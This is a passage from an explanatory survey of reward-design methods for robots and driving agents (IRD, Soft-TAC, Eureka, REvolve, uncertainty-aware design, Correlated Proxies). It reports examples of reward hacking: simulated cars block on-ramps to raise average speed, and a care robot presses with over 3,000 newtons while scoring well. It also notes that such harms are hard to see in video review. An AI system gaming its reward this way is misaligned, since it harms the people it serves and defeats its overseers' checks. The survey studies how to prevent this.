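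Agents trained with those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true difference could be much smaller (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). The result is still surprising because the coefficient only summarised information that everyone had. Perhaps a single number made it easier to tell whether a change to the weights had helped. People with the coefficient still changed the weights almost as many times as the others, 44 times on average compared with 50.

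Muslimani and colleagues then let software find the weights. The coefficient jumps whenever a pair changes order, which makes it hard to optimise, so they replaced it with a smooth version:

Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂)).

Here G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how steeply the tanh curve rises before it levels off at −1 and 1. Suppose α is 1 and the current weights give the preferred trajectory a total reward 10 points lower than the other's. The standard way of learning from preferences, which is based on the same exponential formula as the designer model, would adjust the weights strongly to correct this. Soft-TAC would barely change them, because the tanh curve is almost flat at a difference that large.

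This makes the method less sensitive to careless answers. Muslimani and colleagues also see it as a benefit when no weights could explain an answer because a feature is missing. But such an answer may be the only sign of the missing feature, and it has little effect on Soft-TAC.

In Lunar Lander, the weights learned with Soft-TAC led to landings on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as the weights people had tuned with the coefficient. The standard method's rate was 50%, which was not significantly different from Soft-TAC's. The rate with the simulator's own hand-written reward was 100%.

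The results were clearer in Gran Turismo 7, a detailed racing simulator. The software learned a reward for fast driving by comparing 1,429 pairs of laps and adjusting only the weight on progress along the track.

| Reward | Weight on progress | Average lap time (s) | Incomplete laps (of 552 cars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 | 1.2 |
| Standard method | 0.5 | 277.7 | 11.0 |
| Existing reward | 1.0 | 276.0 | 5.0 |

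The researchers had labelled each pair by lap time, so this experiment tested the software rather than anyone's driving preferences. For the next experiment, they labelled 118 pairs to favour either aggressive or timid driving, using measures such as collisions and overtaking attempts. The software learned weights on overtaking and collisions, and the two rewards produced clearly different driving styles. The aggressive cars collided and left the track more often than cars trained with the existing reward, but did not finish in significantly better positions.

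These rewards controlled a far more complicated car than He and Dragan's, which was modeled as a point on a three-lane highway. But the software learned only one or two weights at a time and kept a single best estimate of each, so it would have returned a value for the collision weight even if the preferences had left that weight undetermined.

### Rewards written by language models

While these researchers tried to help people tune rewards, others had language models do the tuning. The best-known early method is Eureka, published in 2024. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one Eureka run in which a simulated arm had to press a button. The language model received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and wrote eight reward functions as short programs. Eureka trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of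 attempts and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the language model a summary of how each of the reward's terms had changed during training. The language model then revised the reward, and the cycle repeated.

(Researchers in this area also use the abbreviation IRD, for "iterative reward design". It has no connection with inverse reward design.)

As well as adjusting weights, Eureka can write new features, which none of the IRD experiments could do. It also works with ordinary reinforcement learning and doesn't need smooth dynamics or a fast planner. An extension called DrEureka compares the resulting policies on a real robot, whereas none of the IRD experiments used a physical machine.

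But Eureka needs a reliable score for the finished behaviour to choose which reward to keep. That score is easy to write for pressing a button, but for driving it is roughly the true reward that IRD was meant to infer, so the original problem returns when someone has to define success.

REvolve (2025), a method for tasks such as driving, replaces the score with people's judgement. People watch pairs of videos and say which drive is better, and the software turns their answers into chess-style ratings. REvolve keeps its rewards in several separate groups, called "islands", and creates new rewards by altering one or combining two from the same island. A new reward joins its island only if its rating is at least the island's average. People's written criticisms also go into the language model's instructions.

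*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, and REvolve did best overall. This is weak evidence about driving, since none of the tasks involved a car and the human ratings were replaced with scores from the simulators. The study also tested 30 individual design choices, such as showing the language model its earlier attempts. Only four simple choices clearly helped.

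Their most relevant finding for IRD is that the search finds rewards that train well in a particular setting without getting closer to the simulator's own reward, which defines the task. The researchers measured how far each reward was from the simulator's, on a scale where zero means that both have the same best policies. They followed four methods through five rounds of revision on ten tasks. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. It was also almost unrelated to how well the trained policy performed.

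That is close to what the designer model assumes about people. A typical run of the search trains 40 policies on 40 different rewards, so it also produces the alternative rewards and the behaviour they lead to, which were hard to obtain in the IRD experiments. When a person chooses among them, an engineer could treat the choice as a query in the style of Active IRD, with a normalising constant of only 40 terms. The researchers implemented 14 published methods, and none of them uses its rejected rewards in this way. They keep one reward, a ranked population or a search tree, but no posterior over what the person wants.

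Some methods check a reward before training with it. CARD stores trajectories from earlier rounds and rejects a new reward if it doesn't score the successful ones above the failures. This automates the check on preference order. Such checks can be too easy to pass. During development of the comparison paper's own method, each reward was tested for whether it scored an expert's trajectories above random behaviour. The test rejected none of about 600 rewards, so it was dropped.

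The finished behaviour is also hard for people or software to judge from video. Two of the researchers rated clips without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings of task completion correlated with the simulator's score at 0.78 for simple arm tasks, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The policy had scored well on the simulator's own reward, and force is difficult to see in a video.

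A language model that judged the clips from images was least accurate on the highest-scoring policies, so its judgement becomes less useful as the policies improve. The roboticists in He and Dragan's study also judged cars by watching animations, where they could see a near miss but would have had more trouble noticing a quantity that wasn't shown.

### Uncertainty about the code

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, add a measure of uncertainty to the loop. The name suggests something like an IRD posterior, but the uncertainty is about the language model's output. The software asks the language model for several reward functions and counts how often each term appears. For a term r in K samples,

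U(r) = 1 − (number of samples with a matching term) / K.

If six of eight samples include a term for the distance to a door handle, that term's uncertainty is 0.25. If only one includes a term for wrist angle, that term's uncertainty is 0.875. The software uses these values to remove redundant reward functions before training and to decide how much to tune the rest.

A separate program chooses the weights by Bayesian optimisation. It keeps a posterior distribution over how well a policy trained with untried weights would do on a score that someone has already defined, and uses this to pick the weights for the next training run. Neither part of the method represents uncertainty about what the designer wants.

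With this division of labour, the method needed about half as many training runs as Eureka on 35 simulated robot tasks. It raised the average success rate from 47% to 68% on tasks with two robot hands, and from 45% to 79% on another set of manipulation tasks.

Yang and colleagues also looked at why Eureka sometimes got worse as it ran, which happened in 23% of the tasks in one set. In three quarters of these cases, the language model had changed only the weights. On one task it kept returning to the same few settings without progress. This resembles the designer in the two-room example who alternates between two length penalties, except that each attempt here requires a full training run.

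Agreement between samples is a poor guide to whether a reward is complete. If the language model omits the same hazard from every sample, the reward has no term for it and the omission does not register as uncertainty. Rare terms are also often useful. Yang and colleagues found that terms with an uncertainty above 0.9 tended to be ones that human designers had not used, and that removing them made the trained policies worse. High uncertainty can therefore mean that the language model produced a useful term only once, rather than that the designer's intentions are in doubt.

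### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably, such as one that imitates human drivers, instead of inferring intent. It defines a proxy as reasonable if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations that the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy earns.

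The cars that blocked the on-ramps to raise their average speed fit this definition. When cars merge normally, a high average speed tends to go with short journey times, but the correlation breaks down when drivers have to wait behind a blocked ramp.

*Correlated Proxies* prevents this by penalising the new policy for spending its time in different situations from the reference policy. To measure the difference, one can square the share of time the new policy spends in each situation, divide it by the reference policy's share, add up the results and subtract one. Suppose cars under the reference policy block a ramp 0.1% of the time. A new policy that does so half the time has a difference of about 249, while one that does so 0.2% of the time has a difference of about 0.001. A large enough penalty outweighs the reward from blocking the ramp, even though no one has written a rule against it.

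Like IRD, this method relies on a written reward only under familiar conditions, here the situations that the reference policy visits. It does not need IRD's designer model, β or sum over alternative rewards, and it works with standard reinforcement learning in simulations much larger than a gridworld, including one of mixed human and automated traffic.

The engineer has to supply a reference policy that is good enough to trust. For driving, recordings of human drivers are an obvious source, but there may be nothing comparable for a new kind of household robot. The engineer also has to set the size of the penalty, and the right size depends on how closely the proxy tracks a true reward that nobody can observe. Because the penalty is based only on how unusual a situation is, it discourages a safer but rare way of merging as strongly as a dangerous one that human drivers use equally rarely.
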